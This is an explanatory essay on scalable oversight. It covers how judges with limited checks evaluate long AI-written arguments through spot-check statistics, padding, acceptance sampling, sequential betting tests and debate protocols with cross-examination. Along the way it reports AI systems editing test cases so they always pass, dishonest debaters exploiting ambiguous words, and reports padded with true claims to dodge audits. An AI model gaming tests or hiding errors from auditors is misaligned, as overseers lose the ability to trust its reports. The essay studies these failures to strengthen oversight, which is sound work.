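# How to spend a few ground-truth checks on long AI arguments

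## The problem of checking a few claims among many

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to review in full. Much of that work is argument. An AI that writes a research report, a mathematical proof or a legal contract makes dozens or hundreds of claims, single statements that could each be true or false on its own, and draws a conclusion from them. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, must then accept or reject the conclusion. The judge can check only a few of the claims against reality, because each check requires a program run, an experiment or an expert's afternoon. The budget is the number of checks the judge can make for one argument, or the total resources those checks can use.

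### Why claims became cheaper than checks

Until recently, writing a plausible scientific paper took a lot of skilled labour, so a paper's existence was weak evidence that someone had taken trouble over it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that peer review and the other filters of science depended on that labour. AI has removed much of it, but checking a paper has not become correspondingly easier. This is partly because an author starts with a network of claims, evidence and assumptions and flattens it into prose. Every reader who wants to check the paper has to rebuild that network by finding the central claims, identifying the unstated assumptions, and judging whether each piece of evidence supports what the author cites it for.

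Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap on its own. A better generator produces many more plausible papers with almost no extra effort, while a better checker still has to go through them one by one, and paper mills can keep using worse generators anyway. This seems right for most of science, but less obviously so for mathematics, where a computer can sometimes do the checking.

In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models wrote deliberately misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search checked them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. The ratio may be lower for honest reports, but human fact-checkers cost more than an AI agent. In mathematics, *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the price of an attempt at a research-level problem at about $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro and about $350 for a more elaborate agent system. Both took part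 in First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers ended up with 39 solutions, and that each needed at least two referees who were experts in the problem's particular area.

Larger volumes are already arriving. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in their polemic against the release, *The Industrialization of Noise*, that human attention is finite. One can accept this point without sharing their view that the release was "industrial pollution". The much calmer *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) also expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than anyone can verify them unless policy and habits change.

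An argument is "otherwise unverifiable" when the judge can neither redo the work nor tell a sound step from a merely plausible one by reading it, so a few checks are all the judge has to go on. An argument the judge could redo in a free month does not qualify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Skimming it would not help much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also uses legal drafting as its example, and notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

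Plausible errors can fool AI judges too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed AI proofs that presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking structure. Graders who read the proof as a whole tended to miss these errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on marking AI-written solutions to olympiad problems step by step. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, while the best, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of about 87% (the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones). How verifiable an argument is therefore depends a good deal on the judge. Both the models and the proofs they have to mark have improved since then.

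### Kinds of check

The easiest check is usually to rerun code. This takes some computer time and shows whether a program really produces the number in the report, but not whether it was the right program to run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that learned, in badly configured training environments, to edit the test cases so that they always passed. Anyone who reran those tests would have seen them pass.

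Computer-checked proofs have the same strength and a similar weakness. Once someone has written a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, checking it takes very little effort. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label 152,005 proof steps as right or wrong without human annotation. But the computer verifies the statement it is given, which may not be the one people meant to prove. A post on the blog Number 10, *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), examined a website that invites people to point AI agents at open problems and found that many of the machine-accepted submissions addressed the wrong mathematical question.

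Looking up a quotation takes minutes and catches outright invention, but the judge learns little from it about how the AI selected its sources. An AI could quote ten papers accurately and leave out eleven that disagree. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) discusses a test in which 96% of an AI's citations were accurate, and observes that this gives no assurance about how the AI chose and weighted its evidence.

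An experiment can settle claims about the world that no document can, but it is often the slowest check, and costs vary too widely for a single figure to be useful. A false claim may also pass one run of an experiment by chance and fail the next three.

The remaining option is a human expert, and the time this takes is better known. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of labour, including three rounds of review, to get reliable labels for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. This works out at about 16 minutes a step, or two and a half hours a solution. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that four undergraduates labelled 864 proofs in about 90 hours, or roughly six minutes a proof. The problems and the care taken differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the amount of work in a human check can vary widely. Humans also disagree. Two of the undergraduates labelled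 each proof, and a third had to settle the cases where they differed.

Even a small error rate can matter when a checker has to sort a large stream of AI output. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which an AI generates candidate results, a checker filters them, and the AI trains on those that pass. To illustrate their point, suppose that one candidate in a thousand is new and valid, and that the checker wrongly passes 1% of the invalid ones. Even if it never rejects a valid result, it will pass about ten invalid results for every valid one. If half the candidates were valid, it would pass only about one invalid result for every hundred valid ones. The same error rate can therefore become intolerable as the easy discoveries run out and valid new results become rarer.

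### Argument trees and aggregators

How much harm a false claim does depends on its position in the argument. Researchers represent these positions with an argument tree. The main claim is at the top and splits into sub-claims, which split again until each one is small enough to check directly. At every split, a rule called an aggregator, which all parties agree on beforehand, determines the truth value of the claim from the truth values of its sub-claims.

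Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that has carried out a study in quantitative social science. In a small tree for such a study, the main claim might be that a training scheme raised wages. This claim holds only if the data are genuine, the code computes what the paper describes, and the statistical model suits the data, so its aggregator is "all must hold". The claim about the model then splits into 99 sub-claims, one for each published paper on the subject. The judge will believe it if more than half of those papers are correct and support the model, so its aggregator is "most must hold".

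Suppose the agent reports that 66 of the 99 papers favour the model. It would have to be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 before the majority disappeared. But a single false claim about the data, one level higher in the argument, would leave the main claim without support.

A mathematical proof is "all must hold" throughout, so one wrong step invalidates it. In the Hard2Verify data, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Steps that built on an earlier mistake were also marked wrong. A survey of evidence can contain many errors and still reach the right verdict, but only when the margin is wide. If the agent had counted 50 favourable papers out of 99, one bad paper would flip the verdict. Li and colleagues think a judge should be suspicious of any argument that is this finely balanced and also depends on fuzzy human judgments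 at each step, and their debate rules penalise such arguments.

### Debate, oracles and what to count as cost

One way to decide what to check is to have a second AI look for the weak point. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI debaters take turns making short statements about a question until a human judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to attack the weakest part of its opponent's case. In one example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge has to test only that one out of about a billion. The method depends on what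 Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In this example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. They regarded the claim's truth in any particular setting as a matter for experiment.

To prove theorems about such games, theorists replace the check with an oracle, a black box that correctly answers one question per use and must be used sparingly. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle stands for human judgment, search results, sensor readings and responses from other software. They also analyse a noisier oracle, which is closer to real people because its answer to the same question can vary.

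A good debate protocol must be both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater defending a true claim convinces the judge with at least a stated probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if the judge rejects a false claim with at least a stated probability, also above one half, when an honest debater opposes it. Each property is easy to achieve alone, because a judge who accepts every claim has perfect completeness and one who rejects every claim has perfect soundness. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome raises both probabilities.

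"Cost" can mean three things in this literature, and results that look contradictory often turn out to be about different ones.

- The bits that the judge reads. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count these under the name Debate Query Complexity. The transcript itself can be far longer. For a computation with a million elementary steps, their method has the judge read about 23 bits, because one debater writes out every step and the other picks the one to test (a rule known as cross-examination).
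- Oracle queries, meaning the judge's checks against ground truth. When a debater consults the oracle during training, it is only predicting what a human would answer, so the human effort comes from the judge's queries alone. A budget of checks is a budget of these.
- The debaters' own computation. This can be enormous even when the other two costs are tiny. In a tree that splits 99 ways at each of three levels there are about 970,000 leaves. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 protocol could settle such a tree with a single oracle query, but that the computation would still grow with the size of the whole tree.

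### A report of 40 claims

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a version of the problem small enough to work out by hand. An AI has written a report containing 40 claims, 2 of them false, and the judge can check only 5. The judge does not know which claims are false, or whether any are. In the paper's model, the judge makes spot checks, drawing the 5 claims at random, and passes the report if all 5 are true. The judge passes this report about three times in four.

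The model deliberately assumes that every check returns the right answer, though none of the real checks above is guaranteed to. It is also strict in counting any report with a false claim as unreliable, which amounts to the aggregator "all must hold". If the 40 claims were instead 40 pieces of evidence, 27 of them apparently favoured the conclusion, and a simple majority were enough, two false ones would not change the result.

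The judge could also let an opposing AI choose the five claims instead of choosing them at random, or use some easily obtained sign of trouble, such as the writer's own uncertainty. Either method might do much better than random choice, or fail in ways that random choice does not. The judge also needs to know whether five checks are enough for 40 claims, and how many a report of 400 would need. If all five claims turn out to be true, the judge still has to decide what that shows about the other 35, especially if the AI that wrote the report could guess which claims the judge would pick.

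## What a passed spot check shows

Suppose the earlier report of 40 claims has 2 false ones, and a judge checks 5 claims at random. The judge passes the report only if both false claims are among the 35 unchecked ones. The first false claim has a 35 in 40 chance of being unchecked. If it is, the second has a 34 in 39 chance, because 34 of the other 39 claims are unchecked. The product is 0.763, so the report passes about 76% of the time.

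The same reasoning works for a report of any size. Write n for the number of claims, f for the number of false ones and b for the budget of checks. There are C(n, b) ways to pick b claims from n, and C(n − f, b) of those ways pick only true ones. A random draw makes every pick equally likely, so a bad report passes with probability

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

A single check misses the false claims with probability 1 − f/n, so for small samples the probability that b checks all miss is close to (1 − f/n)^b, which is roughly exp(−bf/n). For the 40-claim report, the exponential gives 78% instead of 76%. It becomes less accurate as the checks cover more of the report. With 40 checks on 80 claims, 2 of them false, it gives 37% instead of 25%.

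For a report of 400 claims, the pass rate depends on whether the number of errors grows with the report. If 5% of the claims are again false, or 20 claims, the report passes five checks 77% of the time, about the same as before. If still only 2 claims are false, it passes 97.5% of the time, and the judge needs about 50 checks to bring that down to 76%.

None of this depends on where the false claims are in the report. An AI gains nothing by hiding errors in an appendix, provided the report is finished before the draw and the draw is random. The formula doesn't account for how an AI that expects audits may change how much it writes or how carefully, or for judges who deliberately pick suspicious claims.

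### The predictive value of a pass

The judge doesn't know whether the report is bad, so 76% is not yet the number the judge wants. Bańka and Chudziak define the "predictive value of pass" as the probability that a report is reliable given that it passed. Let p be the judge's probability, before checking, that every claim is true, and let q be the chance that a bad report passes. A good report always passes, so Bayes' rule gives

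predictive value of pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose a judge spot-checks five claims in each of 200 reports, half of them good and half with 2 false claims in 40. All 100 good reports pass, and so do about 76 of the bad ones. Passing the five checks therefore raises the probability that a report is good from 50% to 100 in 176, or about 57%.

A pass multiplies the odds that the report is good by 1/q, here about 1.3, whatever the judge believed beforehand. A judge who starts at 90% ends at 92%, and one who starts at 10% ends at 13%. With so few checks, the judge's final belief depends mostly on the prior. But under "all must hold", a single failed check shows that the report is bad.

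Whether 57% is good enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a good report gains V and accepting a bad one loses L, Bańka and Chudziak's rule is to accept when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). At 57%, that means accepting only if the loss from a bad report is at most about 1.3 times the gain from a good one. For a contract or a safety argument, accepting at 57% seems far too lenient. If the loss were nine times the gain, the judge would need a predictive value of at least 90%.

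The judge has to supply both p and f, neither of which is visible in the report. If a bad report typically had one false claim instead of two, a pass would leave the judge at 53%, and the judge could not tell from the five clean checks which case applied.

### Padding with true claims

Suppose the AI adds 40 true and easily confirmed statements to its report. The original argument is no better, but the report is now more likely to pass a spot check.

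Bańka and Chudziak prove that padding never makes a pass more informative. They write the pass probability q as a product with one factor for each check. The factors are (n − f)/n, (n − f − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. Each is 1 minus a fraction, f divided by the number of claims still in the pool. A larger pool makes that fraction smaller and the factor larger, so q rises with n. The only exception is a report so short that the checks must hit an error, as with five checks on six claims of which two are false. In that case q starts at zero, and padding cannot lower it. Since q appears in the denominator of the predictive value, a higher q makes a pass less informative.

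The table gives the effect for a report that has either no false claims or exactly 2, with a 50% prior probability of each. The budgets for 10 and 80 claims come from Bańka and Chudziak, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a bad report passes 5 checks | Chance that a passing report is good | Checks needed to reach 80% | Checks needed to reach 90% |
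|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |
| 400 | 97.5% | 51% | 200 | 267 |

Whatever the size of the report, the judge needs to check about half of its claims to reach 80% and about two thirds to reach 90%. For a report of 400 claims, that means about 200 checks for 80% and 270 for 90%, which is too many for spot checking.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran the audits on real claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER. People have labelled the claims in both as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. FEVEROUS draws on tables as well as text. The researchers assembled artificial reports of 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims, treating the supported claims as true and the rest as false. For each setting, they built 1,000 good and 1,000 bad reports and simulated 20 random audits of each.

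On FEVEROUS, with 5 checks per report and 2 false claims in each bad report, increasing the length from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of bad reports that passed from 0.220 to 0.880. The share of passing reports that were good fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The overall pass rate rose from 0.610 to 0.940, so someone watching only that rate might have thought the reports were getting better. On FEVER, the share of bad reports that passed rose by nearly the same amount, from 0.222 to 0.878.

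More checks helped somewhat. On reports of 80 claims with 5 false ones, raising the budget from 3 to 10 checks cut the bad-pass rate from 0.819 to 0.500. As reports grew longer, the predictive value fell much less when the number of errors grew in proportion. With a fifth of the claims false at every size, it fell from 0.819 to 0.761. Long reports with very few false claims are therefore the hardest to spot-check.

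These experiments could hardly have come out otherwise, because the dataset labels served as perfect checks and the draws were uniform. The wording of the claims didn't affect the results, so the runs amount to a simulation of the formula, which gives 0.222 and 0.878. They confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how many false claims a real AI report contains, and Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they tested no reports written by language models. Real claims also differ in importance, and their errors may cluster.

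They advise increasing the number of checks as the number of claims grows, or limiting the output's length. A judge who has the argument tree could also exclude any claim that the conclusion doesn't depend on, so that padding is never sampled.

Computer-checked proofs can also reduce the number of claims left to sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point about software testing, where a proof that a program is correct on most inputs means testers need to sample only the rest. Suppose a computer could prove 30 of the 40 claims, and both errors in a bad report were always among the other 10. Five checks on those 10 would catch the bad report 78% of the time, instead of 24%.

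### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced a version of this problem a century ago. An inspector had to accept or reject a crate of parts without testing them all. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, started from the question "How Much Inspection?" They worked on products for the Bell telephone system, and the American military later applied their approach to bullets, which can't all be tested because testing destroys them.

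Dodge and Romig's method sets the highest defect rate the buyer will tolerate and the risk of accepting a crate that bad. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) uses a risk of 10%. For a crate of 1,000 parts with 3% defective, an inspector can keep the risk to 10% by testing 75 parts and accepting the crate only if all 75 are good.

But requiring a sample with no defects is wasteful. Dodge and Romig assumed that a failed sample leads to inspection of the whole crate. If the factory's parts are normally 0.45% defective, 29% of crates fail the 75-part plan and need full inspection, so the average crate takes 340 tests. Testing 170 parts and allowing up to two defects gives the buyer the same protection with an average of 205 tests. Allowing a few errors in the sample could also help when an argument's aggregator tolerates some errors, since the judge would do less work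 on long reports that were good enough.

Sampling like this doesn't help with a proof, where one wrong step can be enough to ruin the whole. If one bad part in 1,000 ruins a crate, the inspector has to test 900 parts to bring the chance of missing it down to 10%. Dodge and Romig knew their tables were not for such cases. They wrote that a buyer who samples gives up the assurance that each piece conforms, and that sampling may not be suitable at all for vital characteristics. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, adds that the main purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept a crate, not to estimate its quality.

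### The rule of three

Sometimes the judge does want an estimate, such as how often a particular AI makes false claims across thousands of reports. If its error rate is r, then b random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − r)^b. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/b, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after b clean checks, the judge can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/b, a result known as the rule of three. If the rate were higher, b checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time.

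After 300 clean checks, the rule of three (3/n) gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the error rate. After five, it gives a useless 60%, but the approximation is poor for such small samples, and the exact bound is 45%. For a single report of 40 claims, one can count the possibilities directly, and five clean checks are compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 17 false claims.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the rule puts its harm rate below 0.57%. If it gives none to 2,100, the rule puts the rate below 0.14%. These are real findings, and Kaur argues against dismissing them. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test.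 Evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

Clean spot checks can put an upper limit on the error rate, but they can't show that there are no errors unless they cover everything. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), the evaluation method produced no false positives on 20 test components, which put an upper limit of 13.9% on its false-positive rate. The method passed because this was below the 20% tolerance set in advance, but the paper explicitly declines to conclude that the method has no false positives.

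For an argument tree, the aggregator determines whether the judge needs to know that few claims are false or that none are. Suppose the judge has established that at most 1% of an AI's claims are false. A survey of 99 papers with a wide majority is then unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion, but a 400-step proof could still contain four false steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole proof would be correct less than 2% of the time.

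When the question is about a rate, a single error can count in the model's favour. In one of Kaur's examples, evaluators want to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. One harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

A clean record can be worth less than the rule of three suggests, because the checks may miss errors. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. In the running example, if a check caught a false claim only four times in five, the bad report would pass 81% of the time instead of 76%.

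The checks may also not be independent. Kaur points out that test prompts often come in families written from the same template, so ten prompts from one family may carry much less information than ten independent ones. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose the judge checks 10 claims from each of 30 reports, and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 checks then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough adjustment. A judge who draws claims at random from one finished report, and only wants to know about that report, doesn't need it, because the pass formula holds however the errors are grouped.

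### Stopping when the results look good

The rule of three also assumes that the judge fixed the number of checks beforehand. In practice, judges often check a few claims, look at the results, and then decide whether to continue.

Suppose a judge wants to show that an AI's error rate is below 10%. Twenty-nine clean checks in a row are enough, since an AI with a 10% error rate would manage them less than 5% of the time. But on the twelfth check the judge finds a false claim, calls it bad luck and starts counting again. A judge who keeps doing this will eventually get 29 clean checks in a row from an AI whose error rate really is 10%. This takes about 200 checks on average, and someone who saw only the last 29 couldn't tell them from an honest test.

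Milder forms of peeking also raise the false-alarm rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated a fair coin and tested it for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, stopping if any test came out positive. Each test alone had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but together they gave a false alarm 16.5% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm becomes certain with unlimited peeking.

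One fix is to treat the test as a series of bets. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) proposes that someone who doubts a hypothesis should bet against it at the odds it implies. The money can be imaginary. The doubter starts with £1, never risks more than they have, and places each bet before seeing the outcome. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the doubter cannot expect to make money. Turning £1 into £20 is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis is false.

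The doubter may stop at any time, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If more than one doubter in twenty could reach £20 and stop there, doubters would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of *ever* reaching £20 against a true hypothesis is at most 5%, however often the doubter looks. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "anytime-valid".

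Zhou and colleagues start from bets simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the judge bets against the hypothesis that at least 10% of the AI's claims are false, using 2% as the alternative. A true claim has probability 0.98 under the alternative and 0.90 under the hypothesis, so it multiplies the judge's money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A false claim multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If every claim checked is true, the judge reaches £20 on the 36th check. One false claim along the way raises the total to 56 checks. The fixed test needed only 29, so the freedom to stop at any time requires seven more checks when no false claims turn up. In return, a judge who finds a false claim on the twelfth check can carry on.

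The judge can run the opposite bet at the same time, against the hypothesis that the AI is at least 90% accurate. If the alternative is 60% accuracy, each false claim multiplies the judge's money by 4 and each true claim multiplies it by two thirds. Suppose the judge starts with £1 and finds a false claim, a true one and then two more false ones. The £1 becomes £4, then £2.67, £10.67 and £42.67, and the judge can stop after these four checks.

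The rule about betting first limits false alarms. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports simulations of a fair coin monitored continuously for up to 500 tosses. A proper betting test raised a false alarm 4.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a version that used a maximum-likelihood fit and so lost the betting guarantee.

Those examples assume a long stream of claims. For a fixed set, such as the 99 papers in a survey, the judge can do better because each check also leaves fewer claims unknown. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives anytime-valid intervals for this case. In its example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws an observer can conclude with 95% confidence that most are green. A judge using a "most must hold" aggregator faces the same kind of question, but under "all must hold" the judge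 would still have to check every claim.

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose each check in light of earlier results. They tested this on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their auditing program started with no information about which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate on them and could then establish that the system fell below the required 83% in some area. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the weak spot from the start needed only about 15 to 25 checks.

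Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. An auditor who is still learning might find the weak spot on the next check, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before the auditor's agreed search budget has run out. Even then, the pass applies only to that auditor's search. In their simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed systems with real weaknesses because they were bad at finding them. The method also looks for weak areas that make up at least 5% of the cases, so a single false claim in a report of 40 claims, at 2.5%, falls below the threshold.

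## Proofs about debate when an opponent can find the flaw

Checking claims at random works poorly on a long report because most of the claims checked are true. Suppose the judge instead gives the 40-claim report to a second AI, asks this opponent to name one false claim, and checks only that claim. If the report contains an error and the opponent knows where it is, a single check exposes it. If every claim is true, the check will confirm whichever one the opponent names, even if the opponent is hostile. The length of the report no longer matters, so padding it with true claims doesn't help hide an error.

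However, a clean result is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to find errors. If the opponent finds an error in 90% of bad reports, a judge who is initially 50% confident that a report is sound should be 91% confident after the opponent finds nothing, compared with 57% after five clean random checks. An opponent that found errors in only 24% of bad reports would be as informative as those five checks. But the judge has to know the opponent's success rate, and asking the same opponent again may not help, because it may miss the same error twice. Most theorems about debate assume that an honest opponent always finds the error, and concern how much a judge could then learn from very few checks.

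### Debate with a polynomial-time judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues analyzed debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

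A judge of this kind working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI can give the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find, as with a large sudoku. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice can make a statement that Bob has no good reply to, and each further exchange adds another layer of replies. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

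The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown how to write every PSPACE problem as a statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z...", ending in a condition that is quick to check. Alice chooses x and z, Bob chooses y, and the judge checks the condition. Alice can always win by choosing well if the statement is true, and Bob can if it is false.

Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a simulation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the state of the simulation at any moment fits on one page. She writes down the final state and the state halfway through. She and Bob then keep halving the disputed stretch, as in the prime-counting example, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can compute. The judge has read about 100 pages to settle a dispute about a simulation that nobody could run in full. Irving and colleagues point out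 that this only works if the simulation is deterministic.

The theorem describes perfect play. In the 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the judge can trust the model's answer on the condition that the model is optimal, which is different from being able to verify the answer. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that efficiently solves problems outside P, so real debaters will not play perfectly, and a safety argument about perfect play does not apply to them. Another replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, while people and machines have fixed limits, and that it is still useful to know what would happen under optimal play. The objection seems right about guarantees. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

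### Trials with people, and cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe testing debate on people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle from the book *Thinking Physics*, and the other defended a wrong one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge decides whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

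They started with online workers who read transcripts, but found it hard to get careful judgments. They then switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters evaded questions. For example, one who was asked directly about ice of varying density claimed not to understand the question and asked a different one in return. Some divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true.

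The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each debater had to support a position with two to four short claims, and the other side raised objections. The next round dealt with only one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This made evasion harder, but the debaters had only 250 characters per argument, and dishonest ones began to exploit ambiguous words.

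The write-up illustrates this with a count of prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. After one round, the dispute has narrowed to the primes up to 10. The dishonest debater claims there are five, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To get five, the debater can count three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total doesn't follow. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second range contains only 7. The argument fails either way, but as long as the word stays vague, the debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that saves that part.

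Cross-examination removes this freedom. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from just after it made the claim, before it knew where the attack would come. In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater can attack the count of two and win. If the copy had chosen the other meaning, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. If the copy gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

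Copying an earlier state is easy with an AI model, which can answer again with the later messages removed. For people, the researchers proposed a workaround using teams of two, in which one member of each team leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner comes back, sees only the early part of the debate, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

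The researchers had not tested this scheme, and readers of the write-up quickly found ways to game it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should issue a challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%. The challenge also lets Alice's partner see the whole debate, so a team could use it only to pass information. One reader suggested yes-or-no questions instead, with Bob's team losing if its two members disagreed. But then Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, and Bob's team could protect itself by always answering yes. Randomly reversing the question would stop Bob's team from doing this if the reversal wasn't obvious.

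These problems mostly concern the human version, but Barnes and colleagues worried about one that also affects AI models. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of it, while still coordinating with its other copies. The researchers suspected that this game has no equilibrium, so training on it could be unstable. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but their debates still had plenty of easy-to-find failures.

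### Why questioning copies extends the reach of debate

Without cross-examination, debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. The transcript has to be short enough for the judge to read. A computer can work out who wins by trying the possible transcripts one at a time, and it needs only enough memory for one.

If each state of the simulation filled a library instead of a page, Alice could give the judge only a summary of the midpoint, and a huge number of different states might fit that summary. She could then use the trick with "between" on a much larger scale. If Bob attacked the first half of the simulation, she could say she meant a state that follows from the beginning, and if he attacked the second half, she could say she meant one that leads to her answer.

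With cross-examination, Bob can ask fresh copies of Alice about any letter in any of these libraries. The copies have seen nothing since the debate began, so they can't adjust their answers to his attack. If they answer consistently, it is as though Alice had written out every state beforehand. Her final answer is wrong, so at least one step in that record must be wrong, and Bob can direct the judge to the few letters involved. If Alice then gives a different letter, Bob can show the judge what her copies answered.

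Debate then reaches the class NEXP, whose problems can have exponentially long solutions that take exponentially long to check. The copies' answers stand in for a solution that nobody could write down or read. Bob must be able to predict the copies' answers. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by treating the two debaters as copies of each other, who therefore know the same things. A reader doubted this because two copies of one person, given separate puzzles, would each spend their time on their own puzzle.

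### Counting the bits a judge reads

PSPACE and NEXP describe which questions a debate can settle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge has to read to settle them. Take a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, where Alice wants the judge to answer 0 and Bob wants 1. Both debaters can see the input, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the input or the debate, choosing each one based on those already read. The rules of the debate are valid if the debater who is right can always force the correct verdict. The debate query complexity of the question is the number of bits the judge needs to read under the valid rules that require the least reading, no matter how much the debaters write.

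To get an upper limit, they represent the computation that answers the question as a circuit of s gates, each taking two bits and producing one. For example, an "and" gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the address of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final gate has the value 1, contrary to what she is arguing, he can point to that instead.
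3. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the values that Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.
4. If Bob's complaint is correct, he wins. Otherwise Alice does.

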